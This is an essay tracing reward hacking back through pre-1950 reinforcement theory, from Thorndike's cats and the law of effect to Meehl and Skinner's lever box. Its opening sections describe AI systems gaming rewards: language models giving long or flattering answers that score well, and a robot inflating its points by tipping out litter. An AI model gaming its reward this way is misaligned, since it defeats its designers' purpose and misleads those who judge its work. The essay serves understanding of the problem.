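# Reinforcement theory before 1950 and the idea of reward hacking

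## What is reward hacking, and what would count as an early version of it?

Reward hacking occurs when a learner trained by reward earns the reward in a way that defeats the trainer's purpose in offering it. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence, where the learner is a computer program and the reward is a number. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a boat-racing game in which the boat went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in current language models when they produce long or flattering answers that score well.

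Between 1898 and 1950, psychologists worked out how rewards shape behaviour, first with Edward Thorndike's law of effect (acts that lead to satisfaction become more likely in the same situation) and later with B. F. Skinner's experiments on rats and pigeons. They spent decades watching animals earn food by whatever means the apparatus allowed. We can reasonably ask whether any of them, or anyone who built machines in those years, noticed that a learner can get the reward without doing the task.

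### Behaviourism and the language of reward

Many of these psychologists were behaviourists, who studied behaviour without appeal to an inner mind. In the school's founding statement, *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) called psychology a purely objective branch of natural science, said its goal was to predict and control behaviour, and drew no line between human beings and other animals. Green (1997), in *Introduction to "Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it"*, writes that the school dominated much of North American psychology from 1920 to 1960. The encyclopedia entry *Behaviorism* distinguishes three positions. The first is a rule of method, which is to study behaviour and leave mental states out. The second is a claim about meaning, that to ascribe a belief to someone is to describe how that person tends to act. The third is a claim about causes, that an organism's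 surroundings and its history of rewards explain what it does. The claim about causes matters most for reward hacking, because it makes training a matter of arranging consequences, without having to explain to the rat what the lever is for.

In ordinary speech, a reward is something pleasant that follows an action, such as a biscuit for a dog that sits. Behaviourists wanted a definition they could check by counting, so they spoke of reinforcement, an event that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. *Behaviorism* gives the standard case. A hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on, food arrives, and the rat becomes more likely to press the lever when it is next hungry and the light is on. Critics have objected that this definition identifies reinforcers by their effect, and that food sometimes has no visible effect on how often even a hungry animal responds. For reward hacking,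 it matters more that the definition leaves out what the trainer wanted. If a dog learns to sit only when it can see the biscuit, the biscuit has reinforced that behaviour, whether or not the trainer wanted it.

A contingency is the rule that determines which behaviour produces a reward, and under what conditions. For example, a parent might give a child pocket money on Saturday if the bedroom floor is clear at noon. The contingency is the rule the parent applies, which may not be the rule the parent had in mind. A child who pushes everything under the bed just before noon still earns the money, even if the parent meant for things to be put away.

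The clear floor in that example is a proxy, meaning something measurable that someone rewards in place of what they want. Exam marks are a proxy for understanding. Skalse and colleagues cite universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to improve their ratings by looking more selective.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. The program tries actions, receives a number after each, and comes to favour those that bring higher totals, without being told which action is correct. A program that chooses which advertisement to show on a bank's website might receive 1 when a visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, and over thousands of visits it will shift towards the advertisements that get clicks. The click is again a proxy, since the bank wants customers.

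### From a cleaning robot to a definition

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) informally describes reward hacking as a case where the designer's objective has a clever, easy solution that satisfies it formally but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward whenever it sees no mess, it can shut its eyes. If it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it can make more of them. If the designer notices that a robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, and so rewards bleach use, the robot can pour the bleach down the drain. The bleach case is an instance of what economists call Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

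To put numbers on the case of the robot that makes its own work, suppose a household robot has one hour to clear 20 pieces of litter from a floor. It can bin one piece a minute, and tipping the bin out onto the floor also takes a minute. The owner wants as much litter as possible off the floor when the hour ends, but the robot earns one point for every piece it drops into the bin.

| What the robot does in the hour | Points earned (the proxy) | Pieces off the floor at the end (what the owner wants) |
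|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Bins 10 pieces and stops | 10 | 10 |
| Bins all 20 pieces and stops | 20 | 20 |
| Bins 20, tips them out, bins 20, tips them out, bins 18 | 58 | 18 |
| Bins 18, tips them out, bins 20, tips them out, bins 20 | 58 | 20 |

As long as the robot never tips the bin, the points match the owner's wish exactly, and an owner who had only seen it work this way would find no fault with the scoring. Tipping breaks the match by letting the robot spend 58 of its 60 minutes putting litter in the bin, and no other plan earns more points. The robot has settled on a behaviour that earns as many points as possible under the contingency the owner set up, which requires no malice and is not a malfunction.

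The idea has a published precursor in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook on artificial intelligence. They warned in a footnote that "you often get what you ask for". If success is measured by the amount of dirt cleaned up, they wrote, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. People use such measures anyway, they added, because weighing the dirt is easier than determining how clean a floor is. In a later edition of the chapter, the vacuum cleaner dumps its dirt back on the floor and cleans it up again, and Russell and Norvig suggest awarding a point for each clean square at each moment instead.

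The owner could change the reward to one for a clean floor, or keep the reward and fit a bin that the robot cannot tip. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward itself is flawed and cases where the learner's surroundings let it bypass the task, but concedes that the boundary is fuzzy. The robot fits both categories, since either change would address the problem. Some of the animal cases very likely will too, because an experimenter whose rat gets food in an unintended way can blame either the rule for delivering food or the construction of the box.

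Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Call any complete way of behaving a policy; each row of the table above describes one. Every policy has two values, P, the total reward it can expect on the proxy, and T, the total it could expect if the reward measured what the designer really wants. The proxy is hackable if the learner has available two policies, A and B, such that

P(B) > P(A) and T(B) < T(A).

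Let plan A be to bin all 20 pieces and stop, and let plan B be the one that ends with 18 pieces in the bin. Switching from A to B raises the proxy value from 20 to 58 but lowers the true value from 20 to 18, so the proxy is hackable.

Their example also uses a cleaning robot, but this one only chooses which rooms to clean. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the two rooms are worth more to the owner. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is safe because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

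The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, on a random half of all days, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true objective. Cleaning only the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy, which omits the kitchen, and 1 on the true objective. Switching from the kitchen plan to the attic plan therefore raises the proxy score but lowers the true one. Skalse and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. When the learner can mix its actions in any proportions, a proxy is safe only if it ranks every policy just as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. When the learner must choose from a finite list of policies, less trivial safe proxies always exist.

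The proof concerns an idealised mathematical model, so it extends to animals only by analogy. But animals' habits also come in degrees, and if something similar holds for them, then nearly every experiment that rewarded an animal for a response had a gap between the reward and what the trainer wanted. The gap alone would therefore be weak historical evidence of reward hacking. The important questions are whether a learner got the reward without doing what the trainer wanted, and whether anyone noticed.

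Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, since it also counts brilliant behaviour that the proxy undervalues. For example, a proxy for washing dishes would give a robot no credit for solving climate change, but this hardly matters, because a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve it. They add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a similar point, that knowing a reward is hackable is not enough to know whether the learner's final policy does any harm.

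Laidlaw and colleagues propose a rival definition in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). It starts from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if the policy that does best on the proxy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. By this definition, the plan that leaves 18 pieces in the bin is hacking if the reference robot bins all 20, but not if it bins ten.

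The last row of the table is awkward in a different way. That robot tips its bin out twice and earns 58 points, but it still leaves a clear floor at the end of the hour, so it loses nothing on the owner's stated objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats a rising proxy with falling performance as a sign of the problem, not an exhaustive definition, because an exploit can raise the score without changing the quality of the work. An owner who looks in only at the end of the hour has no complaint, but one who hoped to sit in a tidy room from the twentieth minute onwards has lost forty minutes of that time.

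### A test for precursors

Psychologists before 1950 seldom wrote down anything like T, so the informal definition suits old records better than the inequality. Under that definition, reward hacking means earning the reward in a way that defeats the purpose of offering it. The historian still has to find out what the purpose was. A cat that gets its fish by an unexpected route has not hacked the reward if the experimenter only wanted to see which route it would take.

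A full precursor of the modern idea needs four things:

1. the idea that reward shapes behaviour;
2. the idea that what a trainer rewards can differ from what the trainer wants;
3. a learner, observed or imagined, that uses the difference;
4. a general statement of the hazard that covers machines.

Two modern texts show how demanding this standard is. Amodei and colleagues meet it in full. They discuss programs that learn from reward, separate the formal objective from the designer's intent, give the example of a robot that shuts its eyes, and present the problem as general to machine learning. The footnote by Russell and Norvig comes close. It includes the gap between objective and intent, an imagined agent that profits from it, and a warning to anyone who sets a performance measure. It lacks the idea that reward shapes behaviour, since their measure is used to judge the agent from outside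 and need not have been used to train it.

Older material falls short in other ways. A tale about a wish that comes true too literally has a gap between the request and the desire, but no reward or learner. A foreman's complaint that workers turn out shoddy goods because the factory pays by the piece includes a reward, a gap and people who exploit it, but no machine. An animal that fails to learn, or learns slowly, is not a precursor, because it has not earned the reward.

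The four pieces need not appear together. A psychologist could have a complete theory of reward and never ask whether the animal was doing what anyone wanted. An animal trainer might know from daily practice that a dog will cheat, but have no theory to explain it and no interest in machinery. An engineer could build a device that learns from success and failure without ever having seen a trained animal cheat.

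## What did Thorndike's law of effect say, and how well did it hold up?

The law of effect is based on experiments with hungry cats. Edward Thorndike ran most of them at Columbia University in 1897 and 1898, as a graduate student, and described them in *Animal Intelligence* (1898). He was 23 and had studied psychology for two years. In *Comparative Psychology and the Objectification of Mind*, Clark (2019) asks whether such an inexperienced student could have designed such an elaborate study alone, and emphasizes Thorndike's training in William James's laboratory course at Harvard.

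Thorndike criticized earlier books on animal minds for being "about animal intelligence, never about animal stupidity". They relied on anecdotes. Dogs get lost hundreds of times, he wrote, and nobody reports it to a scientific magazine, but if one finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers, the story immediately becomes famous. He wanted to test several animals on the same task, under conditions he could repeat.

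Thorndike shut a hungry animal in a box that it could open by some simple act, such as pulling a loop of cord, pressing a lever or stepping on a platform. He left food in view outside and timed how long the animal took to get out. Then he put it back and timed it again. If it failed to escape within a set time, often ten or fifteen minutes, he took it out without feeding it. He used a dozen cats, nearly all under a year old, three dogs and a larger number of chicks.

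Thorndike's typical box for cats measured about 20 by 15 by 12 inches. In box A, a wire loop hung at the front, six inches above the floor, and a string connected it to the bolt on the door. A cat new to the box squeezed at the gaps, bit the bars and clawed at everything within reach, sometimes for eight or ten minutes without a pause, and took little notice of the food. Eventually it caught the loop by accident and the door opened. Over 24 trials, cat 12 escaped in 160, 30, 90, 60, 15, 28, 20, 30, 22, 11, 15, 20, 12, 10, 14, 10, 8, 8, 5, 10, 8, 6, 6 and 7 seconds. Thorndike plotted these times as a curve for each cat and each box, with trials on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis.

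### The thumb-latch and the case against reasoning

Thorndike built some of the boxes in response to a book by George Romanes. Romanes had collected reports of cats that opened latched doors, and concluded that a cat must watch people do it and then reason, "If a hand can do it, why not a paw?" Thorndike fitted one box with an ordinary thumb-latch, 15 inches from the floor. To get out, a cat had to press the thumb-piece and also push the door, or the bar would drop back into its catch.

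Thorndike tested eight cats, one at a time, none of which had seen the latch in use. All eight pressed the thumb-piece as they struggled. Six also pushed the door enough to stop the bar from falling back, and five of the six went on to push it open and reach the fish outside. Three of those five learned the movements so firmly that they went for the latch the moment he put them in. The other two, cats 1 and 6, got out several times, then failed, and eventually stopped trying. Thorndike argued that if three cats in eight can open a latched door by accident, three in a thousand may well do so in ordinary houses, and that people write about those cats.

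Thorndike argued from the shape of the learning curves that the cats did not reason their way out. If a cat had worked out that pressing the latch opened the door, it should have pressed the latch at once on every later trial, so its curve should have dropped suddenly and stayed down. In the complicated boxes, the times fell gradually instead, which Thorndike compared to a path in the brain being worn smooth. Cats 1 and 6 also provided evidence against reasoning, since an animal that had inferred the solution half a dozen times should have been able to infer it again.

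Thorndike also tested whether animals could learn by being guided through an action or by watching another animal do it. A cat that had failed with the latch did not learn when he took its paw and pressed the thumb-piece with it. One chick spent 165 minutes in a pen with a companion that walked out through the exit 36 times, but never followed it.

Thorndike's argument from the curves is weaker than he made it sound. He allowed that a cat might learn a very simple act in a single trial without inference, and some cats nearly did in two of his easier boxes. A sudden drop in escape time in an easy box was therefore not evidence of reasoning, so only the hard boxes could test for it. In some boxes the string ran outside, out of the cat's sight, so even a reasoning animal would have had little to reason from. Individual curves were also jagged. Cat 12 went from 160 seconds to 30 and then back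 up to 90, and Thorndike warned that the slope of any one stretch might be an accident. The failures of cats 1 and 6 are better evidence against reasoning, because the latch was in plain view and they had already worked it.

Thorndike concluded from this that pleasure strengthens the cat's impulse to act, and that the inside of the box then triggers the impulse. The cat never comes to "realize that such an act brings food", he wrote, and so never decides to do the act for that reason. Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, points out that students of psychology often miss that the food is no part of what the animal learns in Thorndike's theory. It works as a catalyst that fixes a bond between a situation and a response, and the animal does not learn to expect anything. Hearst writes that, loosely speaking, the animal comes to "feel like" making a certain movement in a certain place.

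On this account, a cat does not know that its act brings food, so it cannot set out to cheat by looking for an easier act that brings the same food. It can still learn an easier act if it happens on one while struggling and the door opens.

### The law as Thorndike stated it in 1911

The principle was several years old when its name first appeared in print, in 1905 according to Hearst. Later writers quote the statement in Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* (1911), which took its title from the earlier monograph. According to Thorndike, when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction will, other things being equal, "be more firmly connected with the situation", and so be more likely to recur when the situation does. Discomfort likewise weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

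Thorndike also proposed a law of exercise, under which repetition alone strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. He claimed that the laws of effect and exercise, acting on an animal's inborn responses, explain all learning, including imitation and human reasoning.

Thorndike spelled out some of the "other things" that had to be equal, including time and attention. He wrote that if turning a button opened the doors of four boxes after 1, 5, 50 and 500 seconds, a cat would learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never in the last. A cat that nudges the button with its nose while busy clawing at a gap will also learn less about the button than one attending to what its nose is doing. Both conditions bear on what researchers now call credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier act brought about a reward. Thorndike's cat solves it crudely, by strengthening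 whatever was recent and prominent in its behaviour when the satisfaction came.

Thorndike defined satisfaction by an animal's behavior, without reference to its feelings. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep. An annoying one is one that it commonly avoids or abandons. This definition differed from those of his predecessors. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, finds the substance of the law in the earlier work of Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain, who held that pleasure fixes an accidentally successful movement and pain suppresses an unsuccessful one. Spencer assumed that natural selection had matched the pleasant with the beneficial, so that an animal seeking pleasure would on the whole do itself good.

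Thorndike thought that what satisfies an animal matches poorly with what is good for it. Food, sleep and company satisfy an animal and also keep it alive, but he named excitement, overeating and drunkenness as three very potent satisfiers of human beings. He explained that satisfaction depends on the momentary welfare of the nerve cells, not that of the whole body. In his account, people neglect exercise and acquire a morphine habit because the nerve cells "choose their immediate advantage".

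Thorndike saw clearly that satisfaction is a rough guide to what is good for an animal, and that the law strengthens any behavior that satisfies, harmful or not. This gap between satisfaction and benefit is one of the two that matter for the history of reward hacking. The other, between the reward and a trainer's purpose, does not arise in this chapter. Nobody in his examples offers the morphine to get something done, and he advises anyone who wants to teach an animal something to get it to do the thing and reward it when it does.

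### A worked example

The reward half of the law can be written as a short procedure. Thorndike gave no numbers, so the unit of strength and the rule for choosing are simplifications.

1. Give every act the animal might try in this situation a strength of 1.
2. Pick an act at random, with chances in proportion to strength.
3. If satisfaction follows, add 1 to the strength of that act. If not, change nothing. Go back to step 2.

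Suppose a cat can claw the loop, squeeze at the bars or bite them, and only clawing the loop opens the door. Each act starts with a strength of 1, so each has a 1/3 chance of occurring. Each escape adds 1 to the strength of clawing the loop, so the chance of clawing it rises to 2/4, or 1/2, after one escape, 3/5 after two, and (1 + n)/(3 + n) after n.

Suppose each act takes ten seconds and the cat keeps choosing until it gets out. The average number of acts it needs is 1 divided by the chance of picking the right one.

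| Trial | Strengths at the start (claw, squeeze, bite) | Chance of clawing the loop | Average time to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 3, 1, 1 | 3/5 | 17 seconds |
| 4 | 4, 1, 1 | 2/3 | 15 seconds |
| 10 | 10, 1, 1 | 5/6 | 12 seconds |
| 24 | 24, 1, 1 | 12/13 | 11 seconds |

The average times fall gradually, although nothing in the procedure represents food, doors or escape. A single run will be much less smooth, because a cat may by chance squeeze and bite several times on its third trial after getting out immediately on its second. So the law predicts roughly the kind of curve that cat 12 produced. That does not prove the law, since an animal with a vague but growing understanding of the loop might produce the same curve.

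The procedure also shows that the law does not depend on how an act leads to release. In box A, the cat could open the door by clawing the loop, biting it or rubbing against it in the right way, and step 3 would have strengthened whichever of these it had just done. Thorndike let some cats out when they licked or scratched themselves, and they learned to do so even though these acts had no mechanical connection to the door.

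Suppose we add the punishment half of the law, so that an unpleasant failure halves the strength of the act that led to it. If a cat first squeezes at the bars and fails, the strengths of its three acts become 1, 1/2 and 1. Its chance of clawing the loop next rises from 1/3 to 2/5, although it has not yet escaped.

### What Thorndike took back

Around 1930 Thorndike returned to the study of learning, mostly with human subjects, and announced, "I was wrong." Hearst describes the experiments that changed Thorndike's mind. In one, blindfolded people tried hundreds of times to draw a four-inch line. Without feedback, they did not improve, and the lengths they had drawn most often at the start did not become more frequent. They improved when Thorndike told them the length of each line. Repetition alone seemed to do very little, so the law of exercise lost most of its importance.

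Thorndike also revised the law of effect. He let young chicks choose among three alleys, one leading to a minute of what he called "freedom, food, and company" and the other two to half a minute of confinement in a small space. Reward made a choice more likely, but confinement hardly made one less likely. He found the same pattern when people guessed which number or word went with each item on a long list and he answered "right" or "wrong". They tended to repeat the answers he had called right, but did not seem to drop the ones he had called wrong. He concluded that punishment does not weaken a bond directly. It may make an animal vary its behaviour, which gives it more chances to do something that earns a reward. In the worked example, this means returning to the original step 3, in which failure changes nothing.

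The evidence for this revision was poor. The punishment, half a minute alone, was mild compared with the reward, a minute of food and company. Thorndike's son Robert, who ran many of the chick trials, recalled that the birds were often reluctant to enter any alley after a punishment, and that the experimenters did not count those trials. Leaving them out would hide much of the effect of punishment.

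The experiments on people also had a statistical fault. If an item had five possible answers, Thorndike assumed that people would repeat an answer a fifth of the time by chance. But people have favourite answers, which they repeat more often than that without any encouragement. Postman reports that experimenters who measured the natural rate of repetition, instead of assuming it, found that "wrong" did weaken a response, by about as much as "right" strengthened one. Hearst notes that "wrong" also carries less information than "right", since it rules out one answer without indicating which of the others to give. On the effect of punishment, Thorndike's 1911 law has held up better than his later revision.

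In these later years Thorndike described reward as even more mechanical. He now attributed its action to an "O.K. reaction", an unidentified response of the nerve cells that confirms whatever connections it reaches. He wrote that this reaction was "far from logical" and would strengthen wrong, irrelevant or useless connections. His chief evidence, which he considered the most important finding of his career, was that telling people one answer in a long list was right made them more likely to repeat the wrong answers they had given just before and after it. Later researchers confirmed this only for the answers that came after, and Hearst adds that they usually explain it by the similarity of neighbouring positions in a list.

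In a related experiment, Thorndike asked people which of two cards had the longer lines. The lines were equal, and he said "right" whenever the chosen card had a small inkblot. People's scores rose, even among those who insisted that they were judging only length. If that result is sound, these people had shifted without noticing from judging length to choosing the feature that earned approval. Researchers today doubt many demonstrations of this kind because it is hard to establish what a person was aware of.

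### Is the law circular?

Critics had been attacking the law on logical grounds for decades. One old complaint was that a reward comes after the act, and so cannot strengthen something already over. Thorndike answered that the act leaves a physical trace in the nervous system, and that the reward acts on this trace. Postman thought this dispute was largely about words, since nobody doubted that rewards change what an animal does next time.

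The charge of circularity was more serious. Under the law, an act becomes more likely because satisfaction followed it. If the only way to find out whether food satisfies a cat is to see whether the cat learns, the law doesn't explain the learning. Postman wrote that a critic could reword the law as "The animal does what it does because it does it." He thought the rewording unfair, but he found that Thorndike and his associates had not seriously tried to show that their rewards were satisfying except by using them in learning experiments. The O.K. reaction made the circularity worse because it had no measurable properties and an experimenter could infer it only after learning had taken place.

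One reply, made by Ernest Hilgard in 1948, relied on Thorndike's own definition. Hilgard argued that a psychologist can observe what an animal seeks and avoids without teaching it anything, and then test whether those same things strengthen its responses. Because the two observations are separate, the test could show that they don't.

Meehl, in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), gave a fuller answer, which works even if a reinforcer is defined purely by its power to strengthen behaviour. He imagined a Martian who knows nothing of hunger or pleasure watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian lists what happens only on right turns. The rat twists its body to the right, comes closer to a green wall, ends up in a box with knots in the wood, is nearer to the North Pole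 and to a dynamo across the campus, and finds a cup of sunflower seeds. By changing these one at a time, the Martian discovers that only the seeds matter.

So far this is a fact about one maze. The Martian then tries the seeds elsewhere and finds that they also strengthen chain-pulling, lever-pressing and marble-rolling. It tries water and other rewards, and each of them also works across many different acts. Meehl called this generalisation the Weak Law of Effect: anything that strengthens one learnable response in a species will strengthen all of that species' learnable responses. This could easily have been false, since seeds might have reinforced right turns and nothing else.

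Meehl admitted some exceptions. He thought it would be next to impossible to train a very hungry cat to carry a piece of fresh liver across a room and put it in a box, even with food as the reward, because the cat would eat the liver. But psychologists relied on the Weak Law every day. When a hungry animal failed to learn a task for food, they suspected the apparatus or the difficulty of the task, and hardly ever the food.

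Meehl's answer refutes the charge that the law is empty, but he was careful not to claim that it proves the law true. He also distinguished a much bolder claim, the Strong Law of Effect, which says that learning strengthens a response only if a reinforcer of this general kind has followed it. Thorndike's claim to have explained all learning depends on something like the Strong Law.

### Rats that learned without food

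The best-known evidence against the Strong Law dates from 1930, twenty years before Meehl wrote. Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day and counted their errors. One group found food at the end every day, and a second never did. The third found none for the first ten days, then found it on every run from day 11.

The rats without food improved a little but made far more errors than the fed rats. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook chart of the results, shows that on day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the third group did as well as the rats that had been fed from the start. Ormrod (2008) adds that this group went on to overtake the others.

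Under the worked example's rule, ten days without food add nothing to the strength of any turn. A rat that first eats on day 11 has had one reinforcement by day 12, so it should run about as well as the always-fed rats did on their second day. Instead, rats first fed on day 11 ran as well on day 12 as the always-fed rats did that day. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had been learning the layout all along but had no reason to use what they knew until food appeared. Psychologists call this latent learning.

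To defend the law, followers of Clark Hull, whose theory of learning built on the law of effect, would look for a hidden reward, something in the situation that had become reinforcing through past association with food or relief. For example, being lifted out at the end of the maze may have been mildly rewarding. Meehl thought such explanations were legitimate if they could be tested. This one accounts well enough for the small improvement in the unfed rats, but it doesn't explain the sharp improvement on day 12 unless the theory also separates what an animal has learned from what it is currently inclined to do. The 1911 law doesn't make that distinction, because it treats a stronger connection as the same thing as a greater likelihood of responding.

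Tolman went further and argued that rats form a cognitive map, an inner representation of how places are connected. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) contrasts this with the older picture of the brain as a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements, in which the rat responds more and more "helplessly" to each new stimulus. Support for the two pictures varies between experiments. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) reports that latent learning appears in many maze designs, including mazes with doors that stop the rat from turning back, though its size depends on how the rat first explored the maze.

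Another of Tolman's celebrated results has mostly failed to replicate. In his "sunburst" maze, rats trained on a roundabout route seemed to choose a direct path to the food when the old route was blocked. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026) covers 12 studies with 46 experiments that tried to repeat this, and finds that only a few succeeded. It concludes that the sunburst maze is poor evidence for shortcuts, but that there is enough other evidence for cognitive maps.

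Latent learning is consistent with the Weak Law, because food changed what the rats did. But it undermines Thorndike's claim that an animal never knows what its acts lead to. An animal that already knows its surroundings can take a new route to a reward as soon as it has a reason to, without first stumbling on the route and repeating it. If a trainer has left open an easier way to the food, such an animal may find it much sooner than Thorndike's cats would.

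### Pigeons that would not settle

Psychologists are still testing the law. In *Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026), Wasserman, Orr and Li asked whether reward makes behaviour more uniform as well as more frequent, as Thorndike's talk of stamping in one impulse and stamping out the rest seems to imply. Scientific American reported that the pigeons in their experiment seemed to defy the law (*Chaotic pigeons are helping redefine what we know about learning*, 2026).

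Six pigeons each faced a touchscreen with five buttons, and got food after pecking all five in any order. Each button vanished once pecked, according to the University of Iowa (2026), where the researchers work, so a bird could not have pecked the nearest button five times, as the magazine suggested it might have. This left 120 possible sequences (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) that earned food. The experiment ran for 250 daily sessions over about eight months, with some 30,000 runs.

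Each bird tried all 120 sequences. Over time the birds came to favour a smaller set of sequences, as the law predicts. But none settled on a single favourite, and their preferences kept changing. Wasserman called this instability "most definitely not consistent with the Law of Effect". He and his colleagues propose that a lasting tendency to explore counteracts the stabilising effect of reward and helps an animal cope if the rules change.

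How far this contradicts Thorndike depends on how one fills in the details of his law. The procedure in the worked example does not predict that one sequence will dominate. If all 120 sequences start with a strength of 1 and all earn food, a sequence that gets ahead by early luck tends to keep its lead, but on average even the most frequent one makes up only about 4.5 per cent of the runs. The procedure does predict that preferences will freeze, because after 30,000 rewards, one more can change any sequence's share by no more than about one part in 30,000. The pigeons' favourites kept changing, so the simple rule is wrong about freezing and would have to include either some forgetting of old rewards or a separate urge to vary.

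*The modulation of operant variation by the probability, magnitude, and delay of reinforcement* (Stahlman and Blaisdell, 2011) summarises earlier studies in which animals varied their behaviour more when they had less expectation of food. Wasserman's pigeons could count on being fed every time, so they should have varied their behaviour very little, but they kept trying other sequences. An animal that keeps exploring long after it has found a method that works could also find an easier way to the food that its trainer overlooked, and these pigeons had eight months in which to do so.

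## What did Skinner add with operant conditioning?

Thorndike had to put each cat back into its box by hand, and each escape gave him only one measurement. B. F. Skinner wanted a setup in which a rat could act and eat repeatedly without being handled. He began publishing his experiments in 1930, as a graduate student at Harvard, and brought them together in *The Behavior of Organisms* (Skinner, 1938). Psychologists call his apparatus the Skinner box, a name he never used and thought Clark Hull had coined.

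### The lever box and the cumulative record

The box was dark and soundproof, with smooth walls, a food tray and a lever. The lever was a thin brass rod 8 centimetres long, 8 to 10 centimetres above the floor. To press it, a hungry rat had to lift its forelegs, put at least one of them on the lever and push down with a force of about 10 grams. This closed an electrical switch, and a magazine dropped a pellet of dog biscuit into the tray.

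Each press also moved a pen one step up a slowly moving sheet of paper. The line climbed steeply while the rat pressed fast and stayed flat when the rat stopped, so the slope showed the rate of pressing at any moment. In the memoir *Burrhus Frederic Skinner*, Rachlin reports that Skinner once called this device, the cumulative recorder, his greatest contribution to psychology.

The recorder let one person study about two million presses in six years. It gave Skinner excellent records of how often his rats pressed, but for nearly all the presses he knew only how much time had passed since the previous one. He often left the room while an experiment ran, and he estimated that film would have been useful in perhaps one case in a hundred, so he had almost no record of how the rats pressed.

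Skinner first taught each rat to go to the tray when it heard the food magazine, then connected the lever and waited for the rat to press it. An untrained rat presses a lever one to ten times an hour even without a reward. One rat made its first press after 5 minutes, its second 51½ minutes later, its third 47½ minutes after that and its fourth after another 25 minutes. All four presses earned food, but only the fourth had a visible effect on the rate of pressing. The next presses came at intervals of 43, 21, 28, 10, 10 and 15 seconds.

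That was the slowest learner among the 75 rats that learned. Twenty reached nearly full speed after a single pellet. Three other rats, which pressed only about once an hour, had not learned after three hours. Thorndike had treated sudden improvement as a mark of reasoning, but Skinner produced it routinely by first teaching the rat what the sound of the magazine meant. He found it hard to see why this should not count as "insight", although all the rat could notice was that one event followed another.

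### From satisfaction to reinforcement

Skinner removed the idea of satisfaction from Thorndike's law of effect. He defined a reinforcing stimulus by its power to strengthen the behaviour it follows. He denied that this definition was circular, since an experimenter tries various stimuli and sorts them by whether they have this effect. He thought the process was very probably the one Thorndike had named in his law.

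Meehl later pointed out that sorting stimuli in this way explains little until the results carry over to other acts. But it frees the experimenter from guessing what an animal enjoys, and it allows for some unlikely rewards. Skinner gave four rats 60 pellets, each preceded by the sound of the magazine. He then emptied the magazine and connected it to the lever for the first time. The rats pressed the lever a considerable number of times for the sound alone, though none of them had ever earned food by pressing it. Their pressing eventually died away.

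The sound also helped because it was immediate. In other experiments, Skinner found that delaying the reward by as little as two seconds after a press could reduce its effect by a third. If the rat does something else in those two seconds, the reward may strengthen that behavior instead. Thorndike's cats faced the same credit assignment problem when the door was slow to open.

### Any movement that closes the switch

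Skinner divided behaviour into two kinds. A respondent is a reaction that a stimulus triggers, such as a blink when a cinder gets in the eye. An operant is a class of behaviour with no such trigger, which the experimenter defines by its effect on the surroundings. "Pressing the lever" is an operant that covers any movement that pushes the lever down. Skinner noted that the number of different movements that would work was "indefinite and very large".

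Skinner had an experimental reason for grouping together all the ways a rat might press the lever. When he counted every press, the rate of pressing rose and fell in smooth, regular curves. He argued that if he had counted only presses made in a particular way, the curves would have broken up, because he would have left out presses that contributed to them. How a rat presses makes little difference when predicting how often it will press.

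The apparatus also responded in the same way however the rat moved the lever. Skinner mentions that a rat might stand on its hind legs, lose its balance and fall against the lever, closing the switch and releasing a pellet. In some experiments that upset the animals, rats gnawed the lever and incidentally moved it up and down, so he recommended a bar too thick to gnaw. He also fitted a screen above the lever, because a rat exploring the wall might otherwise press it in passing. He treated these as minor nuisances, but he had to change the equipment to exclude them because the switch registered them as ordinary presses.

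Skinner and a colleague, E. B. Delabarre, also tested whether reward could train people to constrict the blood vessels in the arm, which they cannot ordinarily do at will. Constriction makes the arm slightly smaller, so the experimenters based the reward on its measured volume. One subject seemed to succeed, but he was altering the volume of his arm by changing how much air he held in his lungs. He had done this many times before he discovered how he was doing it.

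Skinner then imagined a hungry man who gets food whenever his blood pressure rises. The man might stick a pin in his own arm or exercise hard. Skinner explained that the experimenter has in effect rewarded "any movement producing a change in blood pressure", and that whatever movement produces the change will grow stronger.

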